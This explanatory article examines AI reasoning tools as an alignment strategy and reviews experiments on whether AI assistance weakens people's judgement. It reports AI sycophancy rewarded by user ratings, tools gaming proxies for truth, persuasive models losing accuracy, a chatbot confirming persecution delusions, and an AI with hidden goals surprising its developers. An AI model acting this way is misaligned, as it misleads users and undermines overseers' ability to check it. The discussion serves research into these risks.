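# AI tools for strengthening human reasoning as a priority in alignment research

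## What the strategy proposes and what its critics dispute

Some researchers and funders who worry about advanced AI want to use AI itself to help people reason better. They build or fund reasoning tools, which are systems that estimate how likely an event is, lay out the structure of an argument, or trace a claim back to its evidence. They think that if officials, executives and voters reason better, they will make fewer bad mistakes as AI grows more powerful. Advocates tend to call the field "AI for epistemics", after the ways people arrive at their beliefs.

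Advocates present the strategy as a way to lower the risk from AI, so it competes for money and people with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean anything that keeps humans able to steer AI. A reasoning tool may count as alignment work under the broad definition but not the narrow one, and much of the dispute comes from this difference.

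Most of the advocacy for AI tools that strengthen human reasoning has come from three organisations. Forethought, a research group that studies how society might get through the arrival of advanced AI, wrote most of the arguments. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps people start new organisations, set up a *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* for people building these tools. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, offered funding through a *Request for Proposals* until February 2026, when it stopped taking applications and said it was winding down its forecasting fund. The three are not fully independent of one another, since Lukas Finnveden, who wrote two of Forethought's main pieces on the subject, also gave what Coefficient Giving calls "substantial input" to its request.

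### Relying on a source one cannot check

Most people who hire an accountant cannot check the accountant's work. They sign the tax return because the accountant says it is right, and if it is wrong, they find out from the tax office. Relying on a source for one's beliefs without being able to tell when it is wrong is called epistemic dependence. It is common and mostly harmless. Nobody can check everything, and accountants who do bad work can lose their licences or lose clients to competitors.

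The arrangement can still go wrong in three ways. The accountant may misread a rule. The accountant may also steer the client, for example towards a pension that pays the accountant a commission. And a client who filled in the forms alone ten years ago may lose the skill to do so, and would then notice neither the mistake nor the steering. Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the others. Better training makes the accountant more accurate but not more honest, and an accountant who is both may speed up the client's loss of skill, because the client has less and less reason to check the work.

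All three dangers apply to AI, and Forethought discusses each in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, taking undetected error most seriously. Developers who cannot measure truth directly will train a tool on some stand-in for it, such as whether users find an answer helpful. A powerful tool can then become very good at meeting that standard while its answers become less true in ways nobody notices. A builder with an agenda can also manipulate users simply by offering a product that looks neutral. Forethought adds that a tool that wins trust early may keep it without deserving it, since people will ask the tool which tools to trust. It lists the decline of users' critical reasoning among its lesser worries and uses "epistemic dependency" only for this, a narrower sense than the example of the accountant's client illustrates.

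In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Finnveden gives a reason to rank fading skill higher. Until now, he writes, people and groups have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. Once they can hand their decisions to AI, their own beliefs can become less accurate without their losing influence. The comparison with an accountant also leaves out scale. A careless accountant misleads a few hundred clients, while a flaw in a widely used AI system misleads all its users in the same direction at once.

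The strategy relies on reasoning tools to protect people from sources they cannot judge, but people may be unable to judge the tools either.

### The tools

The tools fall into three families, though a single product can belong to more than one. Forecasting tools estimate the probability of events that statistical models alone cannot predict, a practice known as judgmental forecasting. The company FutureSearch, for example, uses AI to answer such questions. Argument-mapping tools turn a text into a structured record of which claims support or oppose each other. Coefficient Giving hoped to fund "argument analyzers" of this kind, which would split an essay into premises and conclusions and point out where the reasoning fails. Sensemaking tools turn scattered and conflicting evidence into a shared understanding that people can act on. One example is a fact-tracer, which follows a claim back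 from source to source and reports where it began.

One objection is that AI companies will build these tools anyway. Coefficient Giving partly agreed. It expected companies to reduce invented citations and gross factual errors without encouragement, because such errors drive customers away. It doubted that they would fix subtler faults that customers don't mind or even enjoy. Its clearest example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because mild sycophancy makes people like the product more.

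Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also concedes that it is hard to imagine outside effort bringing any important application forward by decades, but considers months possible, and perhaps years for tools with little commercial appeal. A few months could matter if they put a protective tool in place before the danger it addresses. This is the argument for differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. On this basis, Forethought suggests that around 30% of the people working to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters should already be concentrating on useful AI applications. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it also covers negotiation tools and the automation of safety research, so the share for reasoning tools alone would be smaller.

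### From a better tool to a lower risk

A good fact-checker is a long way from a smaller chance of catastrophe. The case for the strategy has to cover that distance in four steps:

1. The tool improves its users' judgement.
2. The people whose decisions matter adopt it.
3. Their decisions about AI improve.
4. The risk of catastrophe falls.

Better judgement is easiest to demonstrate in forecasting, because anyone can check whether the things a forecaster called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Argument maps and explanations have no comparable test. Forethought asks how to tell whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies or is merely satisfying, and admits that people are poor judges of this in the moment. A reader replying to Forethought's *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* reported being unable to trust an AI system to judge whether a paper from an unfamiliar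 field reached reasonable conclusions. The reader suggested that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in coding and mathematics, and lags in philosophy, economics and long-range strategy. If so, the tools will be weakest on the questions leaders most need help with.

Building a good tool does not ensure that people will use it. Coefficient Giving's main intended users were lawmakers, senior officials, and the scientists and executives of AI and biotechnology companies. These people are busy and have their own advisers, and a record of accurate forecasts often fails to persuade them. Finnveden concedes in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that even human judgmental forecasting has not caught on. He suspects the method is useful, but not useful enough to let outsiders who practise it beat experienced professionals who don't. His guess,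 a reasonable one, is that AI forecasting will have an easier time, partly because AI developers already score everything numerically.

It also matters who else adopts the tool. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists*, a post from inside FLF's programme, warns that foresight can bring money and influence, which can then bring better foresight. The post therefore advises builders to choose their audience carefully and to prefer tools that help well-meaning users more than cartels, cliques or AI systems that have escaped control. A tool that works equally well for everyone might improve the judgement of both a regulator and a company trying to evade its rules.

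Even if the right people adopt a good tool, their decisions may stay bad, because people often act badly on accurate beliefs. The head of an AI company might accept that a new system carries a serious risk and release it anyway, believing that a rival will otherwise release one first. Forethought and FLF, which back the strategy, recognize this problem. Both put reasoning tools alongside tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation, because information alone does not end a race that each side would prefer to see stopped.

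Researchers set their priorities based on a threat model, which is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. The last step rests on a threat model in which the cause is human error. Future of Life Foundation staff fear that leaders facing rapid change will be disoriented, misread their situation or fail to act together. Forethought published the boldest version, in which Finnveden attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors", because hardly anyone in power wants a takeover but many underestimate the chance of one. He writes that if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that chance, his own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half. If he is right, this work would be very valuable, but this is one person's estimate of what better beliefs would achieve, and it leaves open whether any tool can produce them. Researchers who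 see the main difficulty elsewhere, for instance in the technical problem of building a powerful system that does what its makers intend, rank reasoning tools lower.

The argument needs all four steps, so modest doubts about each add up. If every step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 24% chance of holding. A one-in-four chance of making a catastrophe noticeably less likely would still be well worth a few million dollars in grants. But good results at one step, such as an AI system that forecasts well, are little evidence that the remaining steps hold.

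### The two objections

Critics who doubt that the work belongs in alignment research could instead classify it as capabilities work or civic technology. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. Civic technology consists of tools that help citizens and public bodies inform themselves, deliberate and decide.

The capabilities objection is that whatever makes an AI system a better adviser also makes it a better AI researcher. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post about safety-relevant AI skills in general, observes that AI systems do poorly at alignment research because they handle messy concepts badly and become unreliable where no answer key exists. They do poorly at AI research for much the same reasons, so fixing these faults for one purpose fixes them for the other. Such fixes also have effects beyond their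 original purpose. Telling a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Faster progress then leaves less time for safety work that needs it, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to excuse an advance on the grounds that somebody else would soon have made it, because markets find improvements efficiently only where well-informed people are already competing hard to find them.

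Critics who raise the civic technology objection accept that the tools may be harmless, even admirable, but deny that they have anything to do with alignment. A fact-checker for voters does not change what any AI system is trying to do. Neither does a neutral government agency that uses AI to give policy advice, which Finnveden proposes on the model of the US Congressional Budget Office. A country could have both and still be home to a company training a system that deceives its developers. The backers' own statements support this point. Forethought describes the series that contains Finnveden's project ideas as "not primarily about controlling AI or aligning AI to human intentions", and Coefficient Giving expected most of the projects it funded to have no direct link to catastrophic risk. In the critics' view, the work should compete for funds with libraries, public broadcasters and open-government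 websites, and paying for it from an AI safety budget takes scarce money and people away from a problem that hardly anyone else is working on.

The two objections seldom apply equally to the same project. Critics could easily call a simple website built on an existing model civic technology, but they could hardly accuse it of advancing AI. A new training method that makes models better forecasters is more likely to be criticized for advancing AI. A project has the strongest claim to be alignment research when its method for helping people follow an argument also helps them catch an AI system's mistakes. Many projects will be hard to classify because, as *Anti-Slop Interventions?* points out, most research in practice has uses for both capabilities and safety.

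Anyone evaluating an experiment, tool or grant programme therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether it leaves people better able to judge for themselves. Getting more answers right while using the tool is not enough to show this, since a pocket calculator does the same for someone who cannot do arithmetic. The evidence has to show whether users notice when the tool is wrong, whether they can resist it when it misleads them, and how well they reason once they no longer have it. The second question is whether the work's main effect makes it alignment research, capabilities work or civic technology.

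## Experiments on whether AI assistance weakens people's own judgement

Researchers have to take an AI tool away to find out whether people have come to depend on it, so the most useful trials let some people work with AI and others without it, then test everyone without AI. Researchers published several such trials between 2024 and 2026, and the results conflict.

Most of the trials measure only skill. Testing people without the tool can show whether they have lost skill, but it can't detect over-reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, because that happens only while people have the tool. A busy expert who has lost no skill may still accept a bad answer that she could easily have caught.

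### Practising with an AI that gives answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The classes differed only in the resources students had while practising. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. Some classes also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. Teachers helped prepare these instructions, which included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

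Practice marks were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control classes, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control classes. According to the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, control students averaged 32 marks out of 100 on a hard exam, so the 17% drop was only about five marks. GPT Tutor students scored less than half a mark below the control classes, though the margin of error allows for a loss of about three marks.

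GPT Base also often gave wrong answers. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem, 51% of the replies were correct. But these errors do not seem to be the main reason students did badly on the exam. Faulty logic, the chatbot's most common kind of error, lowered practice marks substantially but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot mainly as a crutch, copying answers they had not worked out. Students with GPT Base did not notice the harm and thought they had learned as much as anyone. Those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Users' own reports are therefore poor evidence that a tool has done them no harm.

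The trial covered one school and one subject, and the exam came directly after practice, so the loss may have been brief. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, since it had the right answers and it withheld them, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the protection came from the hints.

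*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 software developers, part of a project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each developer had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. All the developers then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. That gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, which researchers would call large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

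The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether developers could work out why a piece of code fails. People who supervise AI-written code need this skill. But the sample was small, and the quiz came minutes after the task. The developers were also learning something new, so the result doesn't show whether AI erodes skills they already had.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials with a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem. After several problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty,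 so the researchers could count how often people gave up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The repeat trial gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first trial, the researchers dropped anyone who solved too few of the practice problems. Weak solvers with AI could pass by asking it for answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The repeat trial removed this flaw by using a separate test at the start, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

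These effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of use, which is alarming if they accumulate but trivial if they wear off within hours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because they tested people immediately. Pay also did not depend on correct answers, so people who had just lost a helper had little reason to try hard, and part of the effect may be irritation rather than weaker ability.

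### Why some trials find gains

A trial at Middlebury College in the United States had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. About half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those who could scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

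The immediate gain is somewhat inflated because more students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, which makes the smaller gain found then more believable. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This counts against the claim that AI simply makes people worse at thinking. However, many experiments in this field use specially built tutoring systems, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

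Differences in what people asked the AI for explain much of the disagreement. In the repeat fractions trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. At Middlebury, only 9% of AI users had it do all the work. Their essays earned much higher marks than the control group's while they had AI, but this advantage was gone a week later. Most of the others had used AI to explain concepts, and they kept more of their gains.

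*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that in these comparisons, researchers randomly assigned who could use AI, but users chose how to use it. People who asked for explanations may therefore have learned more because they were more diligent, not because of the explanations. Six experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes provide better evidence because they randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no gain in knowledge or exam scores.

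Incentives may matter too. The Middlebury students knew that tests were coming and that their pay depended on their results, whereas Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee. But the Turkish students were being graded and still relied on the chatbot. Their practice marks also counted towards their grades, so copying an answer benefited them immediately.

The Middlebury experiment also gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and students who saved time on writing spent more of it reading. Outside a laboratory they could have stopped early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long students spent on mathematics word problems, which AI solves easily, with their time on graph problems, which it handles less well. After ChatGPT's release, time on the word problems fell by about 1.1% a quarter relative to the graph problems when students were unsupervised, but not when they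 were supervised. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, links signs of substituting AI for their own effort in practice to slower growth in skill for most of them, though not for those on the rosters of elite contests. Neither study was randomised, but both fit the view that AI does harm when it replaces effort, and that many people let it do so when they are unsupervised.

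### Skills that people already have

Advocates of reasoning tools hope to reach officials and executives, who already have years of experience making judgements. The worry is that using the tools would weaken their judgement. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during an examination.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The centres began using AI for some examinations in late 2021, and the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before that with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere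 from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, and this time strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

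A later Norwegian study did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. For the experienced doctors, the rate barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start.

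The Norwegian results make a large lasting loss unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31% after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a modest loss is still possible. The evidence on less experienced doctors is limited, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

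Pedersen and colleagues suggest that vigilance may drop while AI help is usually available and recover once it is gone, which would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the last count. This explanation would be reassuring about permanent damage, but less so about reasoning tools, since nobody plans to withdraw them. Their users would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, and would be least watchful when the tool failed.

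Experience may also affect what people gain from using an AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Spotting a polyp is also very different from weighing a contested argument. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) is closer to that task, since it proposes a way to test people after they have checked claims with AI. It cites an experiment over several weeks in which people did better with AI present but showed no detectable improvement in accuracy before receiving help. Their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over the weeks. The paper rightly cautions that the recent experiments in mathematics, reading and programming do not establish a durable loss of skill.

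### What losing the ability to reject bad advice costs

An invented example shows how much depends on the user's ability to turn down a wrong answer. Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 80% of the time. Its user accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves the right one, so the user's score is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

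The pair gets 86% right, compared with 80% for the AI alone. If the user's skill fades until she rejects only one wrong answer in ten, the pair's score falls to 0.76 + 0.02, or 78%, and she would do better to accept every answer the AI gives.

Her remaining doubts now lower her score overall. She loses four points by rejecting 5% of the right answers and gains only two by catching a tenth of the wrong ones. To do better than she would by always accepting the AI's answers, she has to catch more than 20% of its mistakes. That share rises steeply as the AI improves. If she still rejects 5% of right answers, she has to catch more than 45% of the mistakes of an AI that is right 90% of the time, and more than 95% of the mistakes of one that is right 95% of the time. Someone who cared only about the average score would therefore be sensible to stop checking an AI that was accurate enough.

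For many purposes that is fine. Few people mind that relying on satellite navigation has left them unable to steer by the stars. But the advice to stop checking is sound only if the AI's mistakes are random and no single one matters much. If the mistakes all favour one party, a user who always follows the AI will make the errors that party wants, and her overall score may still look excellent. On questions where the AI misleads, the user in the example is wrong half the time while she keeps her skill and nine times in ten after it has faded.

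### Advisers that mislead

AI can already change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the models' instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a bigger model mattered less. The successful methods worked by getting the models to find and use information quickly, and where they increased persuasiveness, they systematically reduced accuracy.

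This is a problem for anyone who judges an adviser by how many facts it can produce. A conversation full of specific claims seems to come from a well-informed source, and few people can check so many claims as they go. The experiments measured persuasion rather than dependence, so we can only infer that people who have stopped checking would be easier to mislead, though the inference is a modest one. Human persuaders may no longer be able to do much to counter AI persuasion, if the title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) accurately describes its results.

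An adviser can also mislead people without anybody intending it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude by whether they might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality. In some of these, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations, users had Claude write their personal messages word for word, and a few later said that the message they had sent "wasn't me".

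One in a thousand is a low rate, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a user did next, and they studied users of only one product. More troubling, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the researchers had flagged as moderately or severely risky. A company that trains its models on such ratings may be rewarding flattery and deference. Flagged conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

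### Designs that keep users thinking

Giving hints instead of answers has the best support. Hints were part of the design that protected the Turkish students, and several of the trials that randomly chose which learners to steer used some version of them. A hint leaves the last steps to the user, who gets practice and has a chance to notice when the hint makes no sense.

Asking users for their own answer first should help in a different way, by giving them something to compare with the AI's answer so that they notice disagreements, though there is less direct evidence for this. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Based on these results, the paper recommends interfaces that encourage a first attempt, delay the help or give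 partial hints, but the experiment did not compare them. A related approach prompts users to reflect on their own thinking as they work, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback reduces how much thinking people hand over to AI.

Showing users evidence they can check should be the most direct way to reduce over-reliance. A quotation with a link to its source lets a reader catch a false claim in seconds. This works only if people follow the link and checking is much quicker than finding the answer from scratch. Shen and Tamkin note that research on over-reliance has concentrated on what users see when they make a decision, such as explanations or a debate between AI systems. These aids can improve the immediate decision without building the user's skill. They can also backfire, because a fluent explanation may make wrong answers look as convincing as right ones.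 The persuasion experiments also suggest that a large amount of information should not be mistaken for evidence.

Any of these designs can fail by making people more suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a warning label leads the user in the yes/no example to reject 60% of wrong answers instead of 50%, but to accept only 85% of right ones instead of 95%. Her score drops from 86% to 80%, the same as if she had accepted every answer. Designers who measure only how many errors users catch would count that label as a success.

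Preserving people's own understanding can take much more time. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 55 students who programmed with or without AI. On one task, students without AI took 11.4 minutes on average, against 5.9 for those with it. Straight afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. A good design should add less time than giving up AI entirely. Among the developers whom Shen and Tamkin studied, those who handed everything to the AI took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The higher score seems well worth the extra two and a half minutes, but the groups had four and seven members and had chosen their own methods.

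Tools that ask for a first attempt are harder to make popular, because they compete with chatbots that just answer, and the thumbs-up data suggest that users will prefer those chatbots. For similar reasons, Coefficient Giving doubted that companies would fix faults their customers enjoy. Liu and colleagues dismiss measures such as question-asking chatbots and limits on use as "band-aids", because users would still be tempted to hand over their work. They may be too pessimistic. The Turkish students who got only hints overestimated how well they had done, which gives little reason to think they resented the tool. But they were in a classroom with a teacher present and no other chatbot to use.

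Some AI tools may build users' skills without requiring them to give up much. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one group of students had an AI tutor that adjusted the order of practice problems for each student, while another group worked through a fixed order. The first group later scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, despite spending no extra time in lessons. It is not known whether an equivalent exists for a civil servant reading a contested report.

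### The test a reasoning tool has to pass

A reasoning tool protects people against dependence if, after months of use, they can still tell when it is wrong, including when someone has deliberately introduced the error.

To test this, researchers would give the tool to one randomly chosen group, an ordinary chatbot to another and neither to a third, and have all three do the same kind of work for several months. They would plant errors in the tool's output, some at random and some slanted towards a single conclusion. Then they would take the tool away and test everyone on new questions, immediately and again some weeks later. They would have to supervise these tests, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

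The tool passes if four things hold:

1. With the tool, users get more right than they would alone, and more than they would by always obeying it.
2. They catch as large a share of its errors after months of use as they did at the start.
3. They catch slanted errors about as often as random ones.
4. Without the tool, they judge new questions no worse than people who never had it.

The last condition needs care because a small trial can easily miss a real loss and find no significant difference. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how small a loss they will treat as none. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* does this and separates results that show no meaningful loss from inconclusive ones. The condition need not cover every skill. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their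 values. A user can safely forget how to format a bibliography, but must still be able to recognise when a source does not support a claim.

Forecasting tools, including those that help people make their own forecasts, would be the easiest to test in this way. To test argument maps and summaries of evidence, the researchers would need questions whose answers they already knew. Requiring a human to make the final assessment does not replace the test, because a person who can no longer recognise a wrong answer will approve it.

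## Finnveden's proposal to advance understanding faster than building, and the capabilities objection

A tool could pass such a test and still make no difference to the danger from advanced AI. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, which Forethought published in August 2024, argues in detail that better reasoning would reduce that danger. It starts from his view that "unforced errors" by people who underestimate the risk of an AI takeover account for most of that risk, and for most of the risk of human extinction.

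Races between rivals are the obvious difficulty. Finnveden answers that a state which took the danger seriously would halt the race among its own companies. He is fairly optimistic that rival states would stop too if everyone involved put the chance of a takeover at 20% or more, but his argument relies heavily on this guess. Two governments could both privately believe the risk is 20% and keep racing because each thinks the other believes it is 2%. Finnveden touches on this when he discusses brinkmanship, where he expects countries to find a better way if the danger is common knowledge. Accurate beliefs would then not be enough, because rivals would also have to know that they shared them.

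### Why early differences might grow

AI might eventually improve people's judgement without help from charities. The case for acting now is that early differences in how well people reason could grow. Finnveden argues that people often accept the truth when they can see it clearly, but that people who reason badly cannot tell which methods lead to it. They therefore keep reasoning badly, while people who reason well find still better methods. He adds that people who believe they are right expect a new way of finding the truth to support their views, so they may welcome it now but oppose it once it contradicts them.

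Forethought developed the idea in its 2026 paper *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*. Its examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which better methods led to better methods, and cults, which cut members off from friends and relatives who might raise doubts. AI adds other feedback loops. What models write today becomes training data for later models, so errors can carry over, and the behaviour of early systems shapes what customers expect and will pay for.

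Societies have some protection against runaway decline. A propagandist needs willing helpers and loses some of them as the lies grow. People who lose trust in their sources also invent new ways to check claims. Forethought expects AI to weaken both protections by doing the helpers' work and by changing the world faster than institutions can adapt.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A few cases in which early advantages grew don't show how often that happens. Forethought also acknowledges that the runaway pattern may be stronger for decline than for improvement. If so, the loops are a better reason to prevent damage, for instance by keeping people from coming to trust slanted tools, than to build excellent tools early.

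Finnveden's remedy is a form of differential development, a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called def/acc. *Beyond Defensive Technology* explains that def/acc puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing down offence. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* describes its agenda as a version of def/acc that concentrates on AI. The preference for speeding things up is partly practical. Forethought argues that one group can speed up a useful application by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may take almost everybody's agreement.

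If nobody intervenes, AI may create dangers before it helps protect against them. In the earlier *Project ideas*, also for Forethought, Finnveden writes that AI's ability to analyse a problem, such as what to do about cheap destructive technology, might arrive before or after its ability to cause that problem. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some users develop while talking to chatbots. He was arguing against the hope that defence stays ahead by default, but his example also supports building defences on purpose.

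### Three comparisons

Finnveden does not want AI to get better at everything sooner. He wants three abilities to grow relative to three others.

One comparison is between an AI's ability to persuade people of true things and its ability to persuade them of anything at all. In 2024, Finnveden cited a test called Web of Lies, in which models seemed much better at arguing for truths than for falsehoods. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues a year later are less encouraging, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Even a good result would not show that users can judge for themselves, since people who believe whatever an honest AI tells them would have true beliefs but no defence against a dishonest one.

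Finnveden also compares understanding the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) with building new technology (coding, AI research, biological research and robotics). He suspects, but is not confident, that understanding should come first, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands, and better understanding might help people avoid both.

His remaining comparison is between knowledge that developers can extract from an AI and use, and knowledge that only the AI can use. A model that learns to predict share prices might form powerful theories about the economy, yet its developers would see only the predicted prices. If an AI with its own goals had enough of this hidden knowledge, it could take its developers by surprise. Closing this gap is a central aim of scalable oversight, which seeks methods that let people judge AI work they could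 not check unaided. This part of the proposal is therefore alignment research even in the narrow sense.

The capabilities objection applies mainly to the split between understanding and building. Finnveden gives four reasons for thinking that people can speed up one without the other:

1. Builders usually get better feedback on whether their ideas work.
2. Builders can more easily make precise mathematical models, and get more use out of them.
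3. Technology tends to divide into specialised parts, whereas understanding means combining messy evidence from many fields.
4. Questions of understanding are often more political, so people have to correct for bias.

He thinks the first two matter most. An engineer who can test ideas quickly can try hundreds of them, or train a neural network that nobody understands, and keep whatever works. A government that wants to know whether a treaty will hold for ten years needs reasoning it can trust before the outcome is known. So a method that helps one may do little for the other.

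Finnveden admits exceptions to all four reasons, some of them important. For example, forecasting next week's news offers excellent feedback even though it is a problem of understanding, and choosing which expensive AI experiment to run is a problem of building that takes a lot of judgement.

### Work that would last

Work that improves AI forecasting this year could be worthless two years later, so Finnveden proposes two filters for choosing projects. The first follows from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that methods able to exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods that encode human expertise. A forecasting system with hand-written steps, such as always looking up how often similar events have happened, will probably perform worse than a later model that decides when to do so. Software that writes forecasting questions automatically should last longer,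 because more computing power yields more questions. The second filter excludes work that AI companies already have strong reasons to do, such as making models that can carry out long tasks.

Past-casting is a good example of work that needs an early start. A model that has seen no data after a certain date forecasts events that have since happened, so researchers can learn which methods suit long-range forecasts without waiting years. This is awkward in practice because websites update old articles, which reveals the outcome, and developers who want to train a model on its data in date order must decide to do so before an expensive training run begins.

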